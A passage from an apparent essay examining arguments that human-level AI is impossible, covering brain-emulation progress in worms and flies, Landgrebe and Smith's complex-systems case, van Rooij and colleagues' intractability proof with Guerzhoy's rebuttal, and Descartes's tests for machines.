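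Researchers can find out which details matter by building models of small brains and comparing them with the animals. White and colleagues published the wiring diagram of the worm's nervous system in 1986, but when Kassan wrote, he could still say that nobody had produced a computer model of that system. Since 2011 a volunteer project called OpenWorm has built a simulated worm that can crawl, but its nervous system does not yet receive sensory feedback from its movements.

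BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, does have that feedback. It contains 136 neurons, each divided into many small compartments, and a body with 96 muscles in a simulated fluid. The model zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real worm does. However, its builders adjusted the strengths of the synapses until the model's neural activity resembled recordings from live worms, so the match in neural activity is not independent evidence. More than half of the worm's neurons are missing, and the model reproduces only one kind of behaviour. Real worms also sleep, search for food and learn to associate certain smells with harm. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm yet includes its neuropeptides.

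A sceptic could reasonably doubt that anyone will copy a human brain when forty years with a worm's complete wiring diagram have not produced a complete copy of the worm. Progress has been slow partly because modellers had almost no other data for a long time. Biologists first controlled the worm's neurons with light in 2005, and they learned to record from many neurons in a moving worm only later. The field is also tiny. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

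The most encouraging results come from the fruit fly. Its brain has about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, and a complete map appeared in 2024 after 33 person-years of checking. Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a working model of more than 127,000 neurons. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses the accumulated charge, and fires when the charge reaches a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons determines how strongly one affects the other, and the chemical a neuron probably releases determines whether it excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to.

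The modellers had to tune only one number, the overall strength of a synapse. They set it so that strong stimulation of the fly's sugar sensors produced about 80% of the maximum response in a neuron that helps to extend the feeding tube. They then used the model to predict which neurons would respond to other tastes or to touch on the antennae, and what would happen if particular neurons were silent or active. When they compared 164 predictions with experiments on real flies, 91% were correct. Shiu is also an author of the 2025 survey that reports this figure, but a separate study used the model to identify circuits that make a fly stop walking.

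This result counts against the idea that a model must include every molecular detail to predict anything. But its scope is narrow. The tests mostly concerned feeding and grooming, in which sensation leads fairly directly to movement. The simulated neurons stay silent until something stimulates them, whereas a living brain is always active. The model also has no body, does not learn, and omits gap junctions, the direct electrical connections between neurons, as well as most of the slower chemical signals that alter a fly's state.

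A copy of a brain can apparently get many individual synapses wrong as long as it preserves the broader pattern of wiring. As many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, and both still show typical worm behavior. But in a model of the fly's visual system by Lappalainen and colleagues, with about 45,000 neurons, performance depended heavily on having the right connections and on knowing which of them excite and which inhibit.

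Some researchers train a neural network to predict brain activity from recordings, without using a map of the brain's wiring. Simeon and colleagues did this with data from 284 worms and could predict activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate, from the rate at which extra data reduced the errors, that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. A similar project used a two-hour recording of about 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish and, as with the worms, predicted the next moment better than longer periods.

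The maps of mammal brains cover only fragments. The MICrONS consortium has mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, after recording the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the living animal. This sample is about 0.2% of the mouse's brain, and by January 2025 people had checked only about 1,700 of the neurons' long output fibres. The largest comparable human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and researchers have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

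The Blue Brain Project built a much bigger model without a wiring diagram, simulating part of a rat's cortex with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. Its builders placed simulated neurons at realistic densities, connected them where their branches came close together, and then pruned the connections to match measured averages. The model reproduced the cortex's spontaneous activity and its response to a moving whisker. But many different settings of such a model can produce similar activity, so a match does not show that the model works as the rat's brain does. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that its connections were only statistically realistic.

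The cost of reconstructing one neuron for a brain map has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm diagram to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, the neurons of a mouse would cost about $7 billion and those of a human about $10 trillion, though mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a young fish. A map of a human brain would fill at least two zettabytes, or two million petabytes, before compression.

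Recording activity may prove harder than mapping. Researchers can take years to map a preserved brain, but they have to record activity while the animal is alive. In a mouse, they have recorded at most about a million neurons at once, roughly 1% of its brain, and nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this gap to last. They propose learning how structure determines function in worms, fish and flies, then using that to infer how neurons behave in a mammal's brain from its map alone. Nobody can do this yet, and a plan to copy the human brain depends on something like it.

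### Whether copying is the only route

All these obstacles apply to copying a brain. They count against human-level AI only if copying is the only way to build it, and a machine that learns, as Turing proposed, does not need a map of anyone's neurons.

Allen and Greaves anticipated this reply. According to AI Impacts' outline, they considered three ways to get the necessary software: understanding the brain, duplicating it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. They judged all three unlikely to succeed by 2045. They doubted the third because AI research was far from its goal and not speeding up, and they expected the complexity brake to slow it too. AI Impacts thought the essay offered too little support to settle the matter. The argument also concerns only timing, since Allen and Greaves allowed that human-level AI might come later. Their case against the third route depends on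 how AI research was going in 2011, so later progress in AI can overturn it even if neuroscience does not advance.

Kassan's answer, which does not depend on dates, was that nobody could properly test a machine that learns, because it has too many possible inputs. The eye has about 127 million light-sensitive cells. Even if each could only be on or off, the number of possible images would have more than 38 million digits. This is one reason developers cannot guarantee how a trained system will behave in every situation. But nobody tests people on every possible image either, and a machine can perform as well as a typical person without such a guarantee.

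A defender of the doubt can also argue that engineers who stop copying the brain give up the only design known to produce human-level intelligence, one that a sufficiently faithful copy would inherit. A machine of some other design might improve for years and still fall short of human level, and counting neurons or operations cannot rule that out. This is a fair point, but the size of the brain is then no longer the obstacle, and the doubter needs a reason to think that other methods will fail. One possible reason is that human behaviour is too complex to model or learn, whatever the machine is made of.

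## The doubt that complex systems cannot be modelled

Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith have made a book-length case that nobody can model human intelligence well enough to build it. Their objections to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle are a small part of that case. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, first published in 2022, set out the main argument in steps, which run roughly as follows:

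1. Human-level AI requires technology with an intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
2. The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system's behaviour, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts it.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
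6. So human-level AI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith (2025) kept this core argument in the second edition and defended it again in a paper of October 2026. They call human-level AI impossible because they think mathematics rules it out, as it rules out a program that solves the halting problem, and they compare the hope of building it to the hope of building a perpetual motion machine. In their view, faster chips would not help, because a computer can only run a model that somebody has constructed. They apply the conclusion to any AI software that anyone might invent, and to machines with the intelligence of a crow as well as a person.

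Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists, so their argument does not depend on a soul. They think the weather cannot be fully modelled for the same kind of reason. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they say that a machine can at best emulate the mind partially, as a weather forecast partially emulates the weather.

### What makes a system complex

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour people can capture in equations. A logic system may be extremely complicated. In *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (2021), they count the language model GPT-3 as one, despite its 175 billion adjustable numbers, because it is an algorithm that a computer carries out. The solar system is another, as long as only gravity matters.

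Organisms, languages and the weather are complex systems. The philosopher Jonathan Simon reviews the book's seven marks of such a system in a reply to it, Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*:

- Its parts come and go, and new types of part can appear.
- Different parts interact in different ways, and a part can change its role.
- Several of the basic physical forces act in it at once.
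- It is non-ergodic, so averages are a poor guide to its path.
- It draws energy from outside and so does not settle into equilibrium.
- Its boundary and possible states change with its surroundings.
- It is chaotic, meaning that small differences at the start can become large ones later.

The argument depends most on the claim that a complex system's parts change. A mathematical model needs a fixed list of variables, and the possible combinations of their values make up the system's "phase space". For an incoming missile, the list is short and never changes. But when a child learns to swim or play tag, describing the child requires new variables. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of a self-driving car that meets a low-flying flock of birds just as a child runs into the road after a ball. They say that new variables can arise at any time, so no list engineers draw up beforehand will be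 complete.

This example is less troubling than it sounds, because the engineers do not have to list every kind of object. The car's cameras record the birds in the same pixels as everything else, just as a driver sees them with the same eyes. The form of the input stays fixed even though the world keeps changing. The car does need to respond sensibly to unfamiliar patterns in that input, but the lack of a complete list of variables does not show that it can't.

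### Ergodicity and the gamble

Landgrebe and Smith regard ergodicity as the clearest way to state their argument formally. A process is ergodic, with respect to some quantity, if following a single case for a very long time gives the same average as looking at a great many cases at once. For a quantity X that varies over time, this means

lim<sub>T→∞</sub> (1/T) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>T</sup> X(t) dt = E[X]

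The left side is the time average, the average value of X along one history as the length of that history, T, grows without limit. The right side is the ensemble average, the expected value of X across all the histories that could have happened. Rolling a fair die is ergodic. One person who rolls it a million times will average about 3.5, and so will a million people who roll it once each. Landgrebe and Smith's example is an idealised bottle of water at rest, in which every molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle over time. Heating or shaking the bottle destroys this property.

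They borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. A player stakes everything on repeated tosses of a fair coin. Heads multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The expected factor for one round is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

which looks like a gain of 5% a round. But a player who keeps going will get about as many heads as tails, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The long-run factor per round is therefore

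√(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949

which is a loss of about 5% a round. Suppose that many players start with $100 each and play 100 rounds. Their expected wealth is then about $13,150, but a player with 50 heads and 50 tails has 52 cents. Only about 14% of players finish ahead, and a few enormous winners account for the high average. Someone who studied the average would learn almost nothing about what will happen to a typical player.

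Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example does not carry over to real complex systems. The gamble produces irregular results from a simple rule that never changes, and they do not think such a rule governs an organism's behaviour. The warning is fair, but it also implies that a non-ergodic process can be easy to model, because anyone who knows the odds can work out every figure in the last paragraph before the first toss.

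A process can also be non-ergodic and easy to learn. Suppose a bag holds two bent coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it for ever. The time average is 90% or 10% heads, depending on the coin, while the ensemble average is 50%, so the process is non-ergodic. Yet after twenty tosses an observer will almost certainly know which coin it is, and can predict the remaining tosses as well as anyone could. Past data would be useless only if the rules kept changing in ways that could not be predicted from it. That is a much stronger condition than non-ergodicity, and the formula does not show that human behaviour meets it.

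### What training data can guarantee

Developers train a neural network by adjusting it until it makes few errors on a set of examples. Its average error on n examples is

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x<sub>i</sub>), y<sub>i</sub>)

where f(x<sub>i</sub>) is the network's answer to example i, y<sub>i</sub> is the correct answer, and ℓ measures how far apart the two are. The developers really want to know the average error on the cases that the network will meet in use. Standard learning theory guarantees that the two averages will be close, given enough examples, but only if both sets of cases come from the same fixed distribution, meaning the same mix of cases in the same proportions.

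Landgrebe and Smith say that human behaviour and its surroundings never meet this condition, so even an excellent score in training does not guarantee good performance later. They first applied this reasoning to conversation. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they argued that human-level AI is impossible because it would have to handle human dialogue, which no mathematical model can capture. Two years later they predicted that any system trained on recorded conversations would soon fail when it took part in one, in a way that showed it could not meet basic human expectations.

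They are right about the standard guarantee, but a method can work well without one. The weather has all the features of a complex system, and forecasts for tomorrow are still useful, although forecasts for next month are not. For human-level AI, what matters is how quickly performance gets worse, compared with a person's, as conditions move away from the training data.

*Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series* (2018) proves limits on forecasting error even for processes whose statistics change over time, without assuming that the influence of the distant past fades. The limits depend on a "discrepancy", a measure of the mismatch between the past data and what comes next, which forecasters can estimate from the data under one further mild assumption. When the mismatch is large, the guarantee is weak, and for something as varied as conversation it might be too weak to be useful.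 A critic would still have to show that human behaviour changes too much for a useful guarantee, not just that it changes.

### Universal approximation

Defenders of neural networks sometimes appeal to the universal approximation theorems, which Cybenko and, separately, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved in 1989. They showed that for any continuous function, meaning one whose output never jumps when the input changes slightly, and any margin of error, however small, some network with a single hidden layer stays within that margin across a given bounded range of inputs. If intelligent behaviour is such a function, from what people perceive to what they do, some network can approximate it as closely as anyone could want.

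Landgrebe and Smith accept the theorems but see three gaps between them and human-level AI. Training on finite data may never find a suitable network, even if one exists. The theorems cover a bounded range of inputs, but situations keep arising in nature that fall outside any range engineers have planned for. The theorems also assume a stable function for the network to approximate, and Landgrebe and Smith doubt that complex systems provide one.

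The objection that the universal approximation theorems do not prove training will succeed is correct. They remove only one possible obstacle, since a network that could represent intelligent behaviour might be impossible to find. The objection that human behaviour does not follow a stable function is weaker. People do answer the same question differently on different days, but a fixed function can also give different answers if its input includes what happened beforehand. The numbers inside a language model normally stay fixed after training, yet its reply to a question depends on the whole conversation so far. Simon complains that Landgrebe and Smith sometimes write as if universal approximation were a limitation of neural networks, when it is a remarkable achievement that makes them useful for a very wide range of tasks.

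### Impossible, or beyond present methods?

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, argues in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) that Landgrebe and Smith's evidence supports only the claim that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems. Their conclusion needs the stronger claim that no method of modelling them could exist. They offer no proof about models of the brain comparable to the proof that no algorithm can solve the halting problem.

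They survey the known types of model, give reasons why each falls short, and make a judgement about the future of mathematics. They say that a method that worked would be a greater discovery than the calculus, and that physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg concluded that nobody would ever make it. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority. He points out that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined the calculus either, yet their descendants invented it. The comparison with perpetual motion also fails, because a perpetual motion machine would break well-established laws of physics, whereas no known theorem forbids new kinds of model.

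Rapaport also notes that the book describes complex systems as ones that nobody can model accurately enough for reliable use in technology. If that is part of the definition, it is trivially true that complex systems resist modelling, and the open question is whether the brain is a complex system in that sense. Defining complex systems by the seven marks avoids this circularity, but then someone has to show that a system with those marks cannot be modelled closely enough for the purpose at hand. Having one of the marks does not always prevent such modelling. Simon mentions that the motions of three or more bodies under gravity generally have no exact solution and can be chaotic, yet NASA has collected samples from one asteroid and knocked another off course. He agrees that living things are much harder to model, because their parts keep changing, and he grants for the sake of argument that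 some complex systems cannot be modelled adequately.

Rapaport's other main objection is that human-level AI does not need a perfect model. This is not entirely fair to Landgrebe and Smith, who deny that they ask for perfection. Their book's definition of an "adequate" model, which Simon quotes, allows any error that makes no difference to the model's purpose. In places, though, they set the standard higher than human performance. For self-driving cars, they ask for the reliability that a mathematical proof would give. No human driver is that reliable, and Rapaport suggests asking whether the cars have fewer serious accidents in total than people do. Landgrebe and Smith also say that conversation programs will miss puns and give routine replies to urgent cries for help. People do both too, and a machine that did them no more often than a typical person would still have reached human level.

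### Whether engineers need a model of the brain

The second step of the argument, that emulating the human brain and nervous system is the only way to build human-level AI, may be the easiest to reject. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that we still don't understand feathers but we can fly. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. He adds that human intelligence varies from person to person, so a machine only has to fall somewhere within that range.

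In a related argument, Simon compares emulating a brain to simulating a hurricane. Meteorologists cannot predict which houses a particular hurricane will hit more than a few hours ahead, but they can simulate a hurricane that behaves like a real one. Similarly, it may be impossible to build a model of one man's brain that would make every choice he makes, particularly when he is torn between two options. But a model that makes different choices could be just as intelligent as he is, just as his sister might be. The unpredictability of individual brains would therefore be a reason to doubt that a person can be copied exactly, but not that something with human-level intelligence can be built.

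Landgrebe and Smith consider the objection that engineers often work by trial and error, without a mathematical model. They answer that if a device does its job, a model of how it works either exists or could be built. For a neural network, they say, the trained algorithm can be written down. This seems right, but it makes the third step of their argument less of an obstacle. Engineers would not need a model of intelligence before they began, because a successful training run would give them one.

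Evolution raises the same difficulty. Landgrebe and Smith reject Chalmers's suggestion that people could repeat what evolution did. They say that nobody knows how to engineer the drive to survive that every organism has, or how to imitate evolutionary pressure outside artificial settings such as a Petri dish, and that emulating evolution would be harder than emulating intelligence. They may be right, but on their own account intelligence arose without any plan, through an immense series of mostly chance events. Evolution produced intelligence without a predictive model of the brain, so such a model cannot be necessary for producing it. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that people, unlike evolution, cannot make an intelligent thing without first being able to model it.

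### Whether people could learn either

People learn from experience even though the world changes, so past data can prepare a learner for new situations. A child learns to talk from a limited number of sentences, spoken by people whose intentions shift and in situations that never repeat exactly. Rapaport asks why a machine could not do the same, and whether his opponents believe that people have some mysterious, vitalistic ability that machines must lack.

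Landgrebe and Smith answer by defining intelligence as the brain's ability to respond adequately to unpredictable processes without any preparation. They hold that a brain can do this without a mathematical model of its surroundings, whereas a computer can do nothing without a model. This is consistent with their materialism, since they attribute the ability to the brain's physical complexity.

It is an exaggeration to say that people handle new situations "without any preparation". A driver who has never met a flock of birds on the road has spent years watching things move, and evolution had shaped animal brains for hundreds of millions of years before that. People probably cope with new situations largely because those situations are partly familiar. Objects still fall, sentences still follow a grammar, and strangers still want roughly what other people want. A machine that learned these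 regularities could rely on them too.

Simon doubts that people handle complex systems as well as the answer implies. They do not foresee next month's weather, so they pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. Most investors do not beat the stock market. People mostly get by with rules of thumb, many of which a computer could easily follow. If responding "adequately" means mastering a complex world, then people do not respond adequately. If it means getting by with rules of thumb, Landgrebe and Smith have not shown that a computer couldn't do it.

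Complexity alone does not produce flexibility, since a hurricane is complex but not flexible. The brain's flexibility might still come from the physical processes that nobody can model, but anyone who argues this would need to identify what the brain does with its complexity that a program cannot do.

In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith are confident that learning systems cannot acquire models that stay reliable while the world keeps changing. They criticise existing benchmarks and expect that tests with constantly renewed tasks, which developers cannot train for, will show machines failing on material absent from their training. This is a forecast about machine performance that experiments can test.

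## The claimed proof that learning human behaviour from data is infeasible

Landgrebe and Smith argue that machines cannot learn to behave as people do, but offer no mathematical proof. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists, claim to have one in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They grant that human thought is a form of computation, so some program must behave as people do. But they claim that nobody could find such a program by training a machine on examples of human behaviour, because the search would take an astronomical amount of time and data. They call their result the Ingenia theorem, after Dr. Ingenia, the engineer in their thought experiment.

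### Intractable problems

Computer scientists call a procedure efficient if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. A procedure that needs 2<sup>n</sup> steps quickly becomes impractical as n grows. When n is 10, n² is 100 and 2<sup>n</sup> is 1,024. When n is 200, n² is 40,000, but 2<sup>n</sup> is about 1.6 × 10<sup>60</sup>, and a cluster performing 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second would need about 5 × 10<sup>33</sup> years. A problem is intractable if no efficient procedure solves it.

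For many problems, nobody knows whether an efficient procedure exists. A completed sudoku, for example, is easy to check, but a large one can be very hard to solve. Computer scientists use "P" for the class of problems that are easy to solve and "NP" for those whose solutions are easy to check. If the two classes were the same, some algorithm would make it easy to solve enormous sudokus, break state-of-the-art encryption and automate the proof of mathematical theorems (Quanta Magazine, 2023). Most computer scientists believe they differ, but nobody has proved it.

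A problem is "NP-hard" if an efficient procedure for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP. Van Rooij and colleagues use "intractable" to mean NP-hard, so their theorem rules out efficient learning only if P and NP are different, as is commonly believed.

### Dr. Ingenia's task

Dr. Ingenia is trying, under ideal conditions, to build a machine that behaves like a person. The data contain no errors or irrelevant details. Each item pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, and Dr. Ingenia can keep drawing more items. Dr. Ingenia can also freely use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The only limit on the finished program is the available memory.

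In the formal version, Dr. Ingenia receives a number K and a way of sampling from a distribution D. The task is to find a program of length at most K for an algorithm A which, with probability at least δ(n), satisfies

Pr<sub>s∼D<sub>n</sub></sub>[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>|/|B| + ε(n)

The symbols have these meanings:

- D is the pattern of situations and behaviours from which the data come, and D<sub>n</sub> is that pattern for situations that take n binary digits to describe.
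- s is a situation, and A(s) is what the algorithm does in it.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B<sub>s</sub> is the set of those that a human might display in situation s. The vertical bars stand for the number of behaviours in a set, so |B<sub>s</sub>|/|B| is the success rate of a random guess.
- ε(n) is the margin by which the algorithm has to beat random guessing.
- δ(n) is the probability that the training produces such an algorithm at all.

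ε(n) and δ(n) can be very small, but they must be "non-negligible", meaning that for some fixed d they stay at or above 1/n<sup>d</sup> once n is large enough. They therefore cannot shrink exponentially.

Suppose there are 1,024 possible behaviours, a person might display 4 of them in any given situation, and a situation takes 100 digits to describe. A random guess succeeds about 0.39% of the time. If ε(n) is 1/n², or 0.01%, the algorithm has to succeed only about 0.40% of the time, and most attempts at training are allowed to fail completely. A machine that performed as well as a typical person would surely do better than that. If the theorem applied to human behaviour, it would therefore be a serious objection to building human-level AI by learning from human data.

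### How the proof works

The proof uses a reduction, which is a way of showing that one problem is at least roughly as hard as another. Multiplication and squaring provide a simple example. Since

(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

anyone with a fast way to square numbers can also multiply quickly, by squaring three times, subtracting and halving the result. If somebody proved that no fast way to multiply exists, it would follow that no fast way to square exists either.

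Van Rooij and colleagues make the same kind of argument about learning, starting from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives a number k and can draw examples, each consisting of a string x of n binary digits and a single digit y, which is 0 or 1. The solver also knows that one of two things is true:

1. Some efficient program M, of length at most k, always predicts y correctly from x, so Pr[M(x) = y] = 1.
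2. No program of length at most k does noticeably better than tossing a coin, so for every such program Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ 1/2 + 1/2<sup>n<sup>1−δ</sup></sup>. (Here δ is a constant between 0 and 1, unrelated to δ(n) above.)

The solver has to work out which of the two cases is true. They are very different, but they can be hard to tell apart because a simple rule can produce data that look random, as a good cipher does to anyone without the key. The hardness of the problem follows from *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022), which settled a long-standing question by proving that learning efficient programs is NP-hard.

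Suppose Dr. Ingenia has an efficient learning method. A solver could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance by giving it the examples, with each x as a "situation" and each y as a "behaviour". The method produces a program, which the solver tests on fresh examples. The solver repeats this many times and keeps the best program. If a program that always predicts correctly exists, at least one run will very probably produce a program noticeably better than chance, whereas no run will if no program can beat chance. The solver can therefore distinguish the two cases efficiently, which contradicts the hardness of Perfect-vs-Chance. So the efficient learning method cannot exist.

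### "Decoys"

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "at best decoys", which look like human minds but are nothing like them. They expect such systems to be wrong in exponentially many situations, however much the systems improve. They extend this conclusion to general abilities such as language, reasoning and perception. They also think engineers could not avoid the problem by building a mind in pieces, because an efficient way to build the pieces and join them would be an efficient way to build the whole.

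They acknowledge that current systems often seem humanlike, but say that anyone who finds an AI very humanlike has not tested it critically enough. In their 2026 paper *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest do allow that AI may mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks".

Good performance on a wide range of tests is normally evidence that a machine has learned what the tests measure. Van Rooij and colleagues treat the theorem as a reason to discount such evidence in advance, which is reasonable only if the theorem applies to human behaviour.

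### Guerzhoy's rebuttal

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argues that the proof does not show that learning human behaviour from data is infeasible. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he points out that D changes its meaning during the argument. When van Rooij and colleagues describe Dr. Ingenia's task, D is the pattern of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any pattern from which a computer can efficiently generate examples. Their appendix assumes a learning method that works "regardless of the distribution". Guerzhoy's paper was a preprint in 2024 and has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published van Rooij and colleagues' paper.

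The reduction needs this broader assumption because the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance do not come from people. A method might learn human behaviour very well but fail completely on strings scrambled by a cipher. That failure would not show that it had failed with people, so the proof would not reach its contradiction.

Human behaviour is also far from arbitrary. A person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and the scenes people look at have the regular structure of natural images. Guerzhoy says the proof does establish that no efficient method can learn every pattern that an efficient program could reproduce. Computer scientists have known this in general terms since the 1980s.

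Guerzhoy shows that something must be wrong with the proof by applying it to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If the "situations" are photographs and the "behaviours" are labels, the mathematics stays the same, and the proof would show that learning to label the photographs is intractable. Yet a neural network learned to label them well in 2012.

A defender of the proof could reply that ImageNet is a fixed collection, whereas intractability is about what happens as a problem grows. Guerzhoy's second example is harder to answer. Suppose a machine has to learn to tell bright images from dark ones, where a bright image has an average intensity of at least 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The proof would imply that this task is intractable too. But a program can do it by averaging the pixels, which is easy for an image of any size, and a machine could learn the rule from examples.

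### Easy cases of hard problems

Guerzhoy compares the mistake to one about SAT, the problem of finding out whether all the conditions in a list can be true together when each condition offers alternatives. For example, someone planning a party might require that Ann, Bob or Carol comes, and that Bob comes or Dave stays away. SAT is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient procedure that solves every such list.

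But if no condition has more than two alternatives, the problem is easy. When the condition is "Ann or Bob" and Ann stays at home, Bob has to come. That may settle whether Dave comes, and the planner can follow the consequences until they run out or contradict each other. With three alternatives, ruling one out still leaves a choice, and the choices multiply. So the fact that SAT is NP-hard doesn't show that a particular list is intractable. One would have to show that this list, or the family of lists it belongs to, is hard.

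In the same way, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard patterns. Van Rooij has studied how people manage when a problem is hard in general. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020), Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, including van Rooij, describe the problem of choosing a rational action in each situation an agent can face. Some versions of that problem are intractable, yet people act sensibly most of the time. Presumably they solve an easier version or only approximate a solution.

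Van Rooij and colleagues say that the theorem gives a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because real engineers have messy data while Dr. Ingenia works under ideal conditions. But they also made Dr. Ingenia's job harder by requiring a method that copes with every pattern. Unless they can show that this extra requirement makes no difference, the result is not a lower bound.

### Whether anyone could repair the proof

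Guerzhoy thinks a better proof is conceivable, but sees three barriers to it. The first is that it would need a precise mathematical definition of "human-like" behaviour, and nobody has one. It is not enough to say that a computer could efficiently generate examples of such behaviour, because a computer can also efficiently generate gibberish, or the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles data in a way that nobody can feasibly reverse.

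A better proof would also have to allow for inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some patterns over others. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 will guess that 10 comes next because they prefer simple rules, although infinitely many other rules fit those four numbers and give a different fifth. Every learning method needs such a preference, and no preference suits every problem. The network that succeeded on ImageNet was a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns in every part of an image. This suits photographs, where an edge or an ear can appear anywhere.

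A method with the right biases might therefore learn human behaviour efficiently, even if a blind search would take forever. Guerzhoy concedes that nobody may ever find those biases, but says no one has proved it impossible. Children learn human behaviour from limited examples, so the biases they are born with must be good enough, at least for a learner with a human body and upbringing.

The third barrier concerns how a defender of the proof could try to avoid describing all human behaviour, by picking out a part of it that is provably unlearnable. People can carry out algorithms, and some algorithms produce output that no learner can predict. Guerzhoy's example is someone who encrypts messages with a one-time pad, a secret list of random digits used only once. If the training data leave out the pad, no machine can learn to predict the encrypted messages. But no other person could predict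 them either, so a machine that failed at this could still have reached human level.

Less contrived examples have other problems. People have limited working memory, so they usually need pen and paper to carry out a long algorithm. If the data include the written steps, learning may become much easier. The data might even include computer code for the same algorithm. A defender of the claimed proof would have to find a part of human behaviour that stays unlearnable when the data are reasonably complete, and show that failing to learn it matters.

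### Where the dispute stands

Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved human-level AI inevitable, and he leaves open whether human behaviour is tractable to learn. But his objection to their proof seems decisive, because the example of bright and dark images shows that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion.

The original authors do not appear to have published a reply. Van Rooij and Guest repeated the claim in their June 2026 paper, writing that the sun will die out before anyone creates human-level AI through machine learning. The paper's preprint does not cite Guerzhoy. In Radboud University's announcement of the paper, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij says that even with astronomical resources technology companies "won't even be able to get close".

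Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, raises a further problem for anyone who thinks that the mind is physical and that no physical process can efficiently produce human-level language. Physical processes on Earth did produce creatures with language, so either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt the common belief that P ≠ NP than to accept such a coincidence.

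This counts against van Rooij and colleagues' wider claim that there is no way to "proceduralise or automate" the creation of minds. It does not refute the narrow claim about learning from human data, since evolution had no human behaviour to learn from.

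## The doubt that the mind has a non-physical part no machine could have

In his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes gave the most famous early argument that machines will fall short of people because they lack a soul. He started from what machines can and cannot do.

### Descartes's two tests

Descartes thought that animals were machines. If someone built a machine with the organs and outward form of an ape, he wrote, nobody could tell it from a real one. But he thought a machine made to look and act like a person would fail two tests.

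One test is conversation. Descartes could imagine a machine that utters words, and even one that asks what you want when you touch it in one place and cries out in pain when you touch it in another. But he did not believe it could vary its words to answer sensibly whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest person can. The right vocal organs are not enough for this, since magpies and parrots can pronounce words without showing any understanding of them. Nor are they necessary for expressing thoughts, since people who are born deaf and cannot speak invent signs to do so.

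Descartes's other test is acting sensibly in every kind of situation. He expected that a machine might do many things as well as people, or better, but would certainly fail at others. A clock measures time more accurately than any person, and he did not count this as a sign of intelligence. He thought that anything with more reason than people would surpass them at everything, so he took excellence at one task combined with helplessness at the rest as evidence of mere mechanism.

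Descartes argued that machines would fail because reason is a "universal instrument" that people can use on any occasion, whereas a machine's parts need a particular arrangement for each action. He concluded that it is "morally impossible" for a machine to have enough different parts to act in all the circumstances of life as reason enables people to act. *God's Machines* (Wheeler 2008) quotes a modern translation that renders "morally impossible" as "for all practical purposes impossible".

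The machines Descartes had in mind could do more than give a fixed response to each touch. He believed that vapours flowing through tiny tubes in the nerves moved the muscles, and that this flow could reshape the brain and so change its later responses. Wheeler points out that such a machine could learn and remember in simple ways. Descartes also thought that the body, without help from the mind, could look for food when its stomach was empty. Wheeler describes Descartes's machine as a collection of special-purpose systems, each producing suitable behaviour within a limited range of tasks.

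### A premise about complexity

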